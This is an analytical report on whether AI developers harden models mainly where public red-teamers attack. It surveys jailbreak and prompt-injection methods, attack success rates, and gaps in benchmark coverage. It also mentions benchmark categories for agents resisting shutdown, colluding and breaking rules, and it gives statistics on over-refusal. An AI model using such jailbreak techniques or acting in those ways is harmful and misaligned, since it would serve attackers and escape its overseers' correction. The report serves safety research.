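# Does AI safety training follow public red-teaming?

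## What is being asked, and what would count as an answer?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from an enormous body of text, some of which deals with fraud, weapons and abuse. Developers therefore train their models to refuse harmful requests, and they add filters. People outside the companies try to break these defences and publish what they find in papers, benchmarks, competitions and social media posts. The question is whether developers strengthen their models mainly in the areas these outsiders test. If so, a model could do well on every published test and still comply with harmful requests in a language, medium or kind of task that few researchers have tried.

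Defences are uneven. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran automated attacks on recent models from Anthropic, the US company that makes Claude, using 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and role-play scripts that a program applies without looking at the model's reply, worked in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8. An attack that used a second AI model to rewrite the request after each reply worked in 8.5%. Defences also vary by type of harm. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that UK government testers needed five hours to break safeguards on biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

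The fixed disguises may fail partly because they have circulated for years and Anthropic has had plenty of time to train against them. But the rewriting attack also comes from a published paper, and it still works. Another reason may be that a disguise that never changes is easier to learn to recognise.

### How developers defend a model, and how attackers get through

Hardening is everything a developer does to make a system resist attack. It begins with safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and resist manipulation. This often includes adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that almost all leading models undergo adversarial training.

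Many developers add separate guard models to screen inputs or outputs for harm. When Anthropic launched its model Fable 5 in June 2026, the new guard models covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. If a guard model flagged a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answered it. The remaining defences had to handle other kinds of harm. One is monitoring, which means checking past use for signs of attack. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests.

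Patching is the repair of a known weakness. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a case from the same month. Researchers at Amazon found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new guard model that blocks their technique in over 99% of cases. The guard model also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Refusing harmless requests is known as over-refusal, and stricter defences usually cause more of it.

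A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer has trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks unlock a single behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests to the same system. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, records that the institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Prompt injection targets agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, to divert it from its user's task. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection.

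A surface is any way into a system that someone can attack, such as a language, a medium like speech, or a tool the model uses. Low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, are an obvious place to look for neglected surfaces.

### Who counts as a public red-teamer

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators by their independence. First-party evaluators work for the developer, second-party evaluators work under contract to it, and third-party evaluators are independent.

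In this report, public red-teaming means red-teaming by people who are independent of the developer and publish their findings. An academic who posts a paper counts, as does a hobbyist who posts a jailbreak. The developer's staff and contractors do not. Government testers and people who collect bug bounties (rewards companies pay for reported flaws) count only for what they publish, not for what they report privately to a company.

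The Amazon case shows why the boundary matters. The researchers were outsiders to Anthropic, but Amazon is one of its partners. Their report led the US government to put export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Outsiders clearly caused a change in defences here, but it is much less clear that publicity did.

### What an attack success rate measures

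The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden output or action:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts × 100%

Another AI model often judges which attempts succeeded. Franco used a panel of five models from five companies and required four to agree. For one attack on Opus 4.8, the panel confirmed only 15.5% of the successes that a first, quicker judge had flagged.

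Even carefully measured success rates can mislead when compared. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which researchers reported 89% success for their own method and 31% for a rival. Their method had 392 chances to succeed on each request, one per sampled answer, while the rival had one. An attack with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries (1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98).

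Franco's two figures aren't directly comparable, because one attempt by the rewriting attack is a search through many prompts, while one attempt with a fixed disguise is a single prompt. Even counted by request, though, the rewriting attack was more successful against Opus 4.8. It worked on 8.5% of the 7,826 requests, while the disguises succeeded 80 times, which is at most about 1% of requests if each success was on a different one.

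Judges can also err differently on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a case in which two systems each give way to exactly half of all attacks and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are nevertheless 60% and 46%, because the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on the first system and to miss real successes on the second. A judge that reads English better than Swahili could create a similar gap between languages that are equally well defended. The requests may also be flawed. One set of supposedly harmful prompts included a question about how to use adult dating apps, which a model can answer without any safety failure.

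A rate may also be low because the system often declines to reply. Under the rewriting attack, Franco got a reply from Opus 4.8 in 91% of attempts and from Fable 5 in 56%. Fable 5's overall rate was 5.0%, much lower than Opus 4.8's. Among answered prompts, the two models' rates were nearly the same, at 10.1% and 9.7%.

Another problem is that a developer may have trained on a published test. Testers can avoid this by using a held-out test, whose contents they keep from both the developer and the public.

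### An idea from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave the name "mismatched generalisation" to the idea that safety training might miss whole regions of a model's abilities. A model acquires its abilities from a vast and varied body of text, while safety training uses a much smaller and narrower set of examples. The model can therefore handle inputs that safety training never covered, and on those inputs it follows a harmful instruction much as it would follow any other.

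The clearest example was Base64, a standard way for computers to encode data as text. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not interpret requests in this form, and the attack succeeded on 3% of them. The attack succeeded on 34% with GPT-4, which was more vulnerable because it was capable enough to interpret them.

The results for Claude v1.3, a model of the same period, look like a small example of the pattern in question. Role-play attacks, including the most popular ones on a website where people shared jailbreaks, succeeded on none of 32 harmful requests, while the Base64 attack succeeded on 38%. Wei and colleagues saw evidence that Anthropic had trained the model specifically against harmful role play, and it refused even a harmless request presented that way. Yet one of the popular attacks worked on 75% of the requests to GPT-4, even though its maker, OpenAI, could read the same website. So publicizing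 an attack was not enough to stop it from working, and something about the company mattered too.

These numbers are out of date. The fixed disguises, which include Base64, now succeed in 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The idea is still in use, though. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) applies it to combinations of attacks, on the hypothesis that a model may resist each attack alone but fail when they are combined.

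Mismatched generalisation explains why a surface is weak when safety training has not covered it, but not how developers choose what to cover. One answer, the attention explanation, is that defences are uneven because developers harden the surfaces that public researchers attack.

### Five claims inside one explanation

The attention explanation bundles together several claims that could turn out differently.

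1. Public attention is uneven. A count of papers, benchmarks and competitions for each surface would test this.
2. Defences are uneven. This calls for attack success rates that are comparable across surfaces, which are harder to get than the number of published rates suggests.
3. The two line up. Surfaces that researchers study heavily should be strong, and neglected ones weak. Exceptions in either direction count against the claim.
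4. Attention is the cause. Evidence could come from timing, if defences improve soon after research appears, or from a developer's own account of why it changed something.
5. Unstudied surfaces stay weak. This fails if safety training generalises to cases that nobody tested, or if developers find the weaknesses themselves.

The first three could all be true and the fourth false if researchers and developers independently care about the same things. The fourth could also be true and the fifth false. For example, developers might respond to papers about English with training that also protects Zulu speakers. Attention would then influence the training but leave few gaps in protection, and the practical worry would mostly go away.

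### What else could produce the pattern

Each rival explanation predicts something different about where the strong defences should be.

| Explanation | Where defences should be strongest | What would favour it over attention |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: developers put the gravest harms first | Harms that could kill many people | A grave harm is well defended although few outsiders study it |
| Number of users | Widely used languages and products | A popular but little-studied surface is strong |
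| Technical difficulty | Surfaces where attacks are easy to recognise or block | A surface stays weak through years of published attacks |
| Cost in over-refusal | Topics with few harmless uses | A developer loosens a defence because it blocks legitimate users |
| General improvement of models | Everywhere, in more capable models | Studied and unstudied surfaces improve equally |
| Reverse causation: developers steer researchers by what they pay for | Where developers had already decided to invest | Rewards for attacks on a surface come before the papers about it |

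Developers' own statements support the severity explanation. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse in that field could be catastrophic, although it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. Two months later it retrained the guard model and cut biology-related blocks by about 85%, so over-refusal also shaped the defence. By Anthropic's account, neither decision was a response to a published attack. A company's explanation of its own conduct is weak evidence about motive, but blocking almost all biology queries is hard to explain as a reaction to particular jailbreaks.

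General improvement looks like the weakest rival explanation. The UK AI Security Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition, and found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Newer models are not reliably safer either. Franco ran two kinds of attack in full on both Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. The success rate was 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, though the later round also used a newer attacking model.

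The institute attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort and resources that developers put in. That is consistent with both attention and severity, since both are explanations of where the effort goes. Technical difficulty is a separate factor. However much research is published, anyone can download an open-weight model and cheaply remove its trained refusals, and the developer cannot patch the copies.

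Causation may also run the other way, with developers' priorities steering public red-teaming. Longpre and colleagues note that bug bounties often exclude harmful content and misuse and concentrate on traditional security flaws. In mid-2026, Anthropic set up a new reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. If researchers go where there are rewards and a team ready to respond, public attacks and strong defences will concentrate in the same areas because the developer chose those areas.

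### A before-and-after comparison

It is hard to infer a cause from a pattern. Suppose researchers study one attack surface and ignore another, and someone measures how often attacks succeed on each before and after the research.

| Invented example | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied surface | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Unstudied surface | 60% | 45% | 15 points |

Success fell by 40 points where there was attention and by 15 points where there was none, so attention might explain only the 25-point difference.

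Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on the parallel trends assumption (Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2026, *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*). Here, the assumption is that without any research, the studied surface would also have fallen by 15 points, to 45%. Nobody can check this directly, since the research did happen.

A common cause could make the assumption false. Suppose the studied surface is a language with 500 million speakers and the other is a language with 5 million. The developer hardens the first because most of its customers use it, and researchers study it because they speak it. The same 25-point gap would then appear even if nobody at the company read the researchers' papers.

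Wang and colleagues show, however, that an omitted cause distorts the result only if it affects both which group gets the treatment and how that group would have changed anyway, so pointing to some difference between the two surfaces is not enough. In their example, the effect of minimum wages on teenage employment, the counties where the wage rose were very unlike the others. But the measured differences explained only about 1.4% of the variation in employment trends, and adjusting for them moved the estimate by less than one percentage point. Severity and number of users are serious rival explanations because each could plausibly both attract researchers and speed up the developer's own work.

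A partial check is whether the two groups were already diverging. In the wage example, they diverged by 3.9% in the year before the change, more than the estimated effect of 2.8%. The equivalent check for AI would track attack success rates on both surfaces over several generations of models before the research began. But a surface that nobody has studied has no record of these rates, and publishing one draws attention to the surface. Private held-out tests are about the only way around this.

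The choice of scale also matters, because trends that are parallel on one scale typically are not on another (*What makes a study design quasi-experimental?*, 2025). Suppose the unstudied surface had started at 30% and fallen to 10%. The studied surface would have improved twice as much in percentage points, by 40 against 20, but equally in proportion, since both rates would have fallen to a third of where they began.

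The 25-point estimate could also be too low. If safety training generalises, research on the studied surface may have caused some of the 15-point fall on the unstudied one. Subtracting those 15 points would then remove part of the effect being measured, and attention to the studied surface could account for as much as the full 40 points.

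## Where do public attack researchers look?

Researchers usually distinguish studied attack surfaces from neglected ones by counting papers, datasets or benchmarks. Most of these counts cover all safety research, which is much broader than attack research. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi et al., 2025) catalogued 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. Of these, 13 were designed to get unsafe answers out of models trained to refuse. Most of the others cover subjects such as social bias, toxic language and moral judgement, or make harmful requests directly. A language can therefore have a fair amount of safety research and almost no published attacks.

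### Languages

For *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025), Yong and colleagues searched the abstracts of papers from the main computational linguistics venues for the words "safe" and "safety". They labelled nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 by the languages studied. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Researchers mostly included other languages in broad multilingual tests and rarely studied them on their own.

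Over the period, the yearly number of papers on English alone rose from 6 to 118, while the number of all other papers rose from 1 to 35. The gap grew from 5 papers to 83, and Yong and colleagues conclude that the imbalance has become more pronounced. English's share of the papers, however, fell slightly, from 86% (6 of 7) to 77% (118 of 153). Seven papers are too few for a reliable percentage, but the figures don't show other languages falling further behind in relative terms. For a developer looking for published attacks to train against, the absolute numbers probably matter more, because 35 papers a year spread over every language except English leave most languages with none.

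The keyword search is imprecise. Yong and colleagues discarded 28% of the papers it returned, and it misses any paper on jailbreaks or toxicity whose abstract contains neither keyword. They also left out other venues, including the big machine learning conferences. The 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts* give an idea of how much that excludes: 68 appeared at computational linguistics venues, 33 at machine learning conferences, and 28 only as preprints.

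Röttger and colleagues avoided keywords for this reason. They put a list of 44 datasets online, added 51 from suggestions, and found the last 49 by following references. Of these 144 datasets, 113 (78%) were only in English, which is very close to Yong and colleagues' share for 2024 despite the different method. Ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with other languages. This method is probably biased too, because the team advertised the list on Twitter and Reddit, where researchers who work in English were presumably the most likely to see it.

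Even research that sets out to go beyond English mostly covers languages with plentiful digital resources. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 papers, selected from about 2,500 search results and two other sources. The datasets covered 111 languages, but Chinese appeared 22 times, French 19 and Italian 18, while languages such as Burmese and Tagalog appeared once. On a six-step scale of digital resources, 89.7% of the datasets included a language from the top step and 7.7% included one from the bottom. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly contained adversarial examples, so only some of this work counts as attack research. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that most multilingual safety benchmarks cover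 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages.

A benchmark may include a language but test little that is specific to its speakers. Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, surveyed 37 benchmarks, 27 for safety and 10 for general abilities. Seven of the safety benchmarks focus on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ability benchmarks. Central Asia, the indigenous languages of the Americas and much of sub-Saharan Africa hardly appear in safety testing. Only eight of the 37 benchmarks consist entirely of material written by native speakers. MultiJail, a well-known jailbreak benchmark, consists of 315 English prompts translated into nine languages. Translated prompts can show whether refusals carry over from English, but they will miss harms that English speakers didn't think of. Researchers building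 an Indonesian benchmark, for instance, identified seven local categories of harm, including regional separatism, that are missing from two standard lists.

Mustafa and Wu also scored each benchmark's quality, but those scores are less reliable than their counts. When the second author rescored 12 of the benchmarks, the two agreed exactly on 51% of the scores.

Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, but researchers commonly class it as low-resource. It is missing from the ten non-English languages that Krasnodębska and colleagues found most often, while Italian, with far fewer speakers, comes third. Comparing the two helps to test whether defences follow researchers' attention or the number of speakers. Italian should be better defended than Bengali if attention drives defences, and worse defended if the number of speakers does. The comparison isn't clean, because models are also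 trained on much more Italian text, and a language's speakers are not all paying customers.

### Kinds of risk

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks using a risk-management grid that separates risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them. Of these, 170 test only known and well-understood risks, typically with fixed prompts. Another 33 search for new forms of risks that researchers already expect, for example by having a program generate variations on known attacks, and two look for risks they don't expect.

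The remaining five deal with problems that machine learning researchers have documented well but safety testers rarely address. One such problem is that models perform worse on data unlike their training data, and mismatched generalisation is an example of this.

Some of the imbalance comes from the benchmark format. A benchmark is a test that other people can rerun, so its makers have to decide beforehand what counts as a failure. Hobbyists and competition entrants search more freely, and a review of benchmarks misses much of what they do. Benchmarks of known risks can also cover little-studied attack surfaces. For example, a list of standard harmful requests translated into Zulu would test known risks in a language that few attackers have tried.

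Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of which risks they leave out. Similarly, Yong and colleagues found that only half of the English safety papers documented the limits of their language coverage. A good score may therefore come with no warning about what the test omitted.

Most public benchmarks also don't account for how serious a harm is. Yu and colleagues found 36 that distinguish degrees of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinctions. A typical benchmark counts writing an insult and helping with a weapon as one failure each. So if developers grade their defences by severity, they are unlikely to have taken the grading from public benchmarks.

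Benchmarks differ in emphasis. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts from several benchmarks by meaning and finds six fairly distinct clusters of harm. One dataset leans towards privacy and another towards self-harm, with some overlap between benchmarks. The paper measures similarity of topic, so two benchmarks can share a cluster without sharing any prompts.

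### Agents

Research on agents is newer and is spread across more kinds of failure. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, found by searching four databases, following references and going through conference proceedings. The table shows how many benchmarks have each risk as a main target. The numbers add up to more than 40 because some benchmarks have two main targets.

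| Risk | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents interacting | Agents collude or leak data to each other | 9 |
| Memory | An attacker plants false material in an agent's stored notes | 7 |
| Autonomy and control | An agent resists being shut down | 6 |
| Privacy | An agent sends out confidential data | 6 |
| Prompt injection | A web page diverts an agent from its task | 5 |
| Tool misuse | An agent deletes the wrong files | 5 |
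| Direct misuse | A user asks an agent to commit fraud | 4 |
| Misaligned goals | An agent breaks rules to hit a target | 4 |
| Physical and wider environment | A household robot carries out a dangerous order | 3 |
| Robustness | An agent acts on a fact it has made up | 0 |

The category with the most benchmarks, interacting agents, is also rather limited. All nine benchmarks run in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and give the agents a fixed set of tools. Only two had passed peer review by early 2026, compared with three of the five for prompt injection. Counting benchmarks also gives a widely used test the same weight as one that nobody has adopted.

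The empty category is less of a gap in attack research than it looks, because seven benchmarks cover robustness in part and most of the failures in this category are accidents that need no attacker. The same applies to another gap that Li and colleagues point out. None of the 40 benchmarks tests whether an agent drops an instruction such as "confirm before acting" when it condenses a long history to save space.

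Li and colleagues also sorted the benchmarks by where the pressure to misbehave comes from. In 13 benchmarks, the attacker plants material in the agent's surroundings, as in prompt injection. The user asks for something harmful in only four. Jailbreak research on chatbots, by contrast, is mostly about harmful requests from users, so a developer that followed public research would have had a lot of material on such requests to chatbots and much less on such requests to agents.

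Benchmarks also become rarer as the setting gets closer to real use. Of the 40 benchmarks, 34 run in a sandbox and one runs on live systems. Twenty-six restrict the agent to a fixed set of tools. The first author alone assigned the risk categories. Three language models then checked them and suggested no change in 99.1% of cases, but Li and colleagues warn that this probably overstates reliability, because the models were given the existing labels first.

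### Images, speech and video

Counts by medium are less complete. Röttger and colleagues excluded image and audio datasets, along with datasets for models that combine text and images. Of the 27 safety benchmarks in Mustafa and Wu's survey, 25 use only text and none use video. Of the other two, one tests toxic speech in 30 languages and the other combines images with text in ten languages.

Their survey makes images look more neglected than they are, because they were collecting multilingual work. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026), which introduces the benchmark that combines images and text, compares it with nine earlier ones. These include MM-SafetyBench (5,040 items) and FigStep (500), neither of which is among Mustafa and Wu's 37. The comparison covers photographs, text shown as an image, and mixtures of the two, but not sound or video. Together, this evidence puts text well ahead and images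 probably second, but there is too little of it to tell how far speech and video lag behind.

### The same few hundred requests

A typical jailbreak paper tests a new method on an existing list of harmful requests. Four lists appear often. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) reports 520 requests in AdvBench, 400 in HarmBench and 313 in StrongREJECT, and JailbreakBench has 100. Even with no overlap, the four lists would total 1,333 requests, about a sixth of the 7,826 that Franco used to test Anthropic's models.

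Many researchers use far fewer requests. A 50-request subset of AdvBench has been in use since 2023, and *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) calls it the most common benchmark in earlier black-box jailbreak research, where the attacker sees only the model's replies. That is a remark by researchers in the field, not a count of papers, but other recent work fits it. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) uses the same 50 requests for most of its main experiments, with two other lists as a check. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, uses JailbreakBench's 100 requests.

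The lists are also related. *TwinBreak* (2025) describes HarmBench as an improved AdvBench with the redundant requests removed, and says JailbreakBench takes some of its requests from HarmBench. *Graph of Attacks* (2025) gives the many duplicates in the full AdvBench set as one reason for using the subset. A paper that reports results on three of these lists has therefore tested fewer independent requests than the totals suggest. Working out how many fewer would require a prompt-by-prompt comparison, which these descriptions don't provide.

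Reuse was increasing when Röttger and colleagues made their count. Of the 43 datasets published in 2023, 10 took some or all of their material from older ones. In 2024, 34 out of 59 did.

Short lists of requests give imprecise results. With 50 requests, each success moves the attack success rate by two percentage points. If an attack works on five of them, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate on similar requests runs from about 4% to 21%. Two methods that score 10% and 18% on the subset may well be equally effective.

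Attack methods vary widely even though the lists of requests are narrow. Researchers keep the requests fixed so that they can compare methods. A developer that learned from this literature would see many ways to disguise a request but comparatively few things to ask for. If researchers' attention shapes defences, we would expect models to resist a broad range of published disguises but to be weaker on harmful topics that the lists leave out. A separate test is needed to show whether models do better on the public requests than on new ones.

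### Why researchers cluster

Cost is one reason researchers use the 50-request subset of AdvBench. An attack may need hundreds of replies for each request, and researchers who test commercial models pay for every reply. At 392 sampled replies per request, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' example, the subset takes 19,600 replies per model and the full AdvBench takes 203,840. *Graph of Attacks* mentions the expense of regenerating earlier results, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives efficiency as the reason for its choice.

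Researchers also want to compare their results with earlier ones, which is easiest when they test the same requests. Once a few influential papers had used the 50-request subset, anyone with a new method had good reason to use it too. Peer reviewers' preferences may reinforce this habit, a possibility Yong and colleagues raise only in a footnote. Their effect would be hard to separate from researchers' own wish for comparability, since a reviewer who asks for a standard benchmark usually wants a comparison.

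The choice of language depends more on who the researchers are. About half of the datasets in *SafetyPrompts* are handwritten, mostly by the researchers who published them, and people write in languages they know. Sixteen of the twenty most productive organisations are American. Paying others to write or translate is expensive. A dataset of hate speech in 15 African languages took more than 20 institutions and outside funding, and adapting another benchmark's prompts into 28 languages meant paying professionals between $19 and $54 an hour. Safety training can also get in the way of translation. When researchers tried to translate one Chinese and English benchmark with ChatGPT, the model refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered the unsafe answers, so they switched to another translation service.

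Funding can attract researchers' attention. Singapore's government has invested in AI safety, and two of the three benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu rate highest for handling dialect and mixed languages come from Singapore.

If researchers choose AdvBench because it is convenient and English because they speak it, their choices are partly independent of what developers consider important. Shared priorities would then be less likely to explain why defences are strong in the areas researchers study most. English is an exception because it also matters commercially to developers.

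Some of this attention comes from AI developers themselves. Of the 144 datasets in *SafetyPrompts*, 75 had at least one author from industry, with Meta contributing to 13 and Anthropic to 9. A count that includes developers' own datasets partly measures their interests.

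## How do public attacks and benchmarks reach a lab's safety work?

Public research can affect a model's defences only if it reaches the people who train and patch the model. It can reach them through training data, private reports, bounties, competitions and government testers. For some of these routes, there is good evidence that a model changed as a result. For others, the public evidence shows only that the information reached the developer.

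### From a published attack to a changed model

The most direct route is to train a model on published attacks. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset for this purpose, WildJailbreak, in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. They took about 17,000 harmful prompts from two public collections of real chatbot conversations and used GPT-4 to identify the tactics people had tried. Other models then applied combinations of these tactics to new harmful requests. The dataset has 262,000 prompts with responses, including harmless prompts that only look like jailbreaks.

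The team fine-tuned a small version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, with and without this material. In their test, 71.0% of disguised harmful requests succeeded without it and 1.7% with it. The drop was probably larger because the same process had produced the training and test requests. Against jailbreaks that people had shared online, the success rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. Including the harmless look-alikes in training also reduced refusals of harmless requests. A version trained only on the harmful requests refused 54.4% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% for the version trained on all four types of data.

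Jiang and colleagues trained another version on older public safety data, which included jailbreaks that people had shared online. The success rate for jailbreaks of that family fell from 66.0% to 27.3%, but the rate for WildJailbreak's test requests fell only from 71.0% to 67.7%. As the attention explanation predicts, the model learned to resist the published attacks but remained almost as vulnerable to the others. However, this is one experiment on a small model from 2023, and commercial developers disclose little about their safety data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, which reports the company's tests of the model, mentions training on public and private datasets without naming any.

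Outsiders can also report a flaw privately, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. Anthropic suspended access on 12 June 2026, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page by the software company Bike4Mind. On 1 July, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5 was back with a new guard model. Those 19 days include the time the government took to lift its export controls, so they don't show how long the patch took.

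*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer that responds much faster. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risks are acceptably low. The developer collects jailbreaks that its guard models catch or that people post online or submit to a bounty. It adds them to its training data and updates both the model and the guard models every 24 hours. It also buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for an amateur attacker. Under this system, posting an attack online would lead to a fix almost automatically. But the 24-hour cycle is an assumption, and nobody has shown that a real developer works this quickly.

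Publicity affects how Anthropic ranks jailbreaks. Anthropic rates their severity on four scales: how much ability the attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. Posting a jailbreak online raises its rating on the last scale, which makes the same flaw count as more severe and presumably more urgent to fix. This is fairly direct evidence for the attention explanation. However, Anthropic doesn't state how much weight each scale carries, so a famous jailbreak that helps an attacker very little might still rank low.

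Bug bounties and competitions give outsiders a reason to look for flaws. Another Anthropic system card lists a "live bug bounty across surfaces" among its tests of prompt injection in agents, so the company uses bounty hunters' findings when it assesses a model. Some bounties pay only for jailbreaks related to biological misuse.

The security company Gray Swan runs the Arena, a public platform where people compete to break AI models. It trained an automated attacker called Shade partly on techniques from the Arena, then used it to test Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Shade tried to get useful answers to 100 harmful queries and 100 queries that could serve good or bad purposes. It succeeded with only two, both from the second group. Techniques from a public competition thus reached a developer's tests, though this time they exposed little to fix.

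The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, describes finding and fixing vulnerabilities with companies as a key part of its work. Its testers broke the biology safeguards of a leading model in ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. On a model released six months later, they needed over seven hours and had to develop a new attack. The institute attributes the improvement to additional layers of defence and faster repair of universal jailbreaks, among other things. It names neither model, so the comparison can't show that a particular private report led to a particular repair.

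### Finding flaws without public research

Developers also find weaknesses themselves, for example by studying logs of real use. OpenAI takes some of the difficult requests in its safety tests from real use of its products and others from human red-teaming. To look for over-refusal, Anthropic sampled logged cybersecurity conversations with Opus 4.7 and 4.8, had an AI model pick out the purely defensive ones, and checked how many Fable 5.1's guard models would block. They blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's guard models did.

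Logs may also contain a wider range of attacks than research papers do. Jiang and colleagues counted the distinct kinds of tactic in several sources:

| Source | Prompts | Kinds of tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Real chatbot conversations | 16,854 | 5,688 |
| One collection of shared jailbreaks | 666 | 510 |
| Three academic attack methods | 398 to 400 each | 118 to 162 each |
| Three public safety training datasets | 500 each | 66 to 84 each |

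The first row has an advantage because it covers far more prompts. In the next two rows, which are easier to compare, the shared jailbreaks were much more varied than the academic methods. A developer that learned only from papers in 2024 would have missed a lot of what ordinary users were trying. Companies with popular chatbots can see these attempts in their own logs, whether or not anyone publishes them.

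Lab staff also find problems through their own reviews, without a published attack. In one such case, Anthropic's policy experts noticed that the model behind Fable 5.1 sometimes treated self-harm as a valid way of coping with distress, even while discouraging it. Before launch, the company partly corrected this by changing the standing instructions it gives the model on claude.ai, its consumer chatbot. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately 60% of the time without any standing instructions and 94% of the time with the full set.

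Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that its policy allowed the work in one case and each request taken individually in the other ten. In four of those ten, the testers still obtained a working exploit with help from a second, less capable model. An outside researcher who published the same result might well have called it a jailbreak. When the developer decides what counts as a flaw, private reports may lead to fewer fixes than the testers expect.

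Developers increasingly automate the search for jailbreaks. OpenAI found universal jailbreaks through automated red-teaming and improved GPT-5.6's safeguards against them. It then used new techniques to train its next model, Astra, to refuse more cybersecurity jailbreaks. On OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic has an AI attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model under test. The attacker learns when the safeguards have blocked it and can return to an earlier point to try something else.

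These methods still draw on public knowledge. Shade learned partly from competition entries, and Anthropic's automated tests include well-known software flaws such as Log4Shell, which became public in 2021. Staff red-teamers presumably also read jailbreak papers. Even so, a developer with its own attackers can find weaknesses that no outsider has published, so areas that outsiders haven't studied needn't stay weak. How much this helps depends on what the attackers test. Anthropic's automated attacker targets cybersecurity tasks, so it won't find that a model gives bad answers in Bengali about drugs.

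### What developers report testing

Anthropic published its system card for Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The table lists the main safety tests in the card and who made them.

| Area | Tests that Anthropic reports | Who made the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian | Anthropic |
| Media | Mostly text, with some images that users share in conversations about disordered eating | Anthropic |
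| Harm categories | Requests in 16 policy areas, and longer conversations on topics such as surveillance and violent extremism | Anthropic |
| Cyberattacks | An automated attacker and red-teaming by outside companies | Anthropic and the outside companies |
| Agent tools | Harmful requests involving coding and computer use, and prompt injection in coding, computer use and web browsing | A mixture, including an external benchmark |
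| Political bias | 1,350 pairs of prompts from opposing viewpoints | Anthropic, which has published the test |
| Social bias | Bias Benchmark for Question Answering | Academic researchers |

Most of the tests that bear on jailbreaks are internal. In its chapters on cyber safeguards and harmful requests, Anthropic reports no scores on AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT or JailbreakBench, four lists of requests that often appear in academic papers. The company may still use them privately for testing or training, but it evidently doesn't depend on them to persuade readers that its safeguards work. Anthropic appears to have kept the same broad structure in its November card for the next model, judging by the section headings in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on that card.

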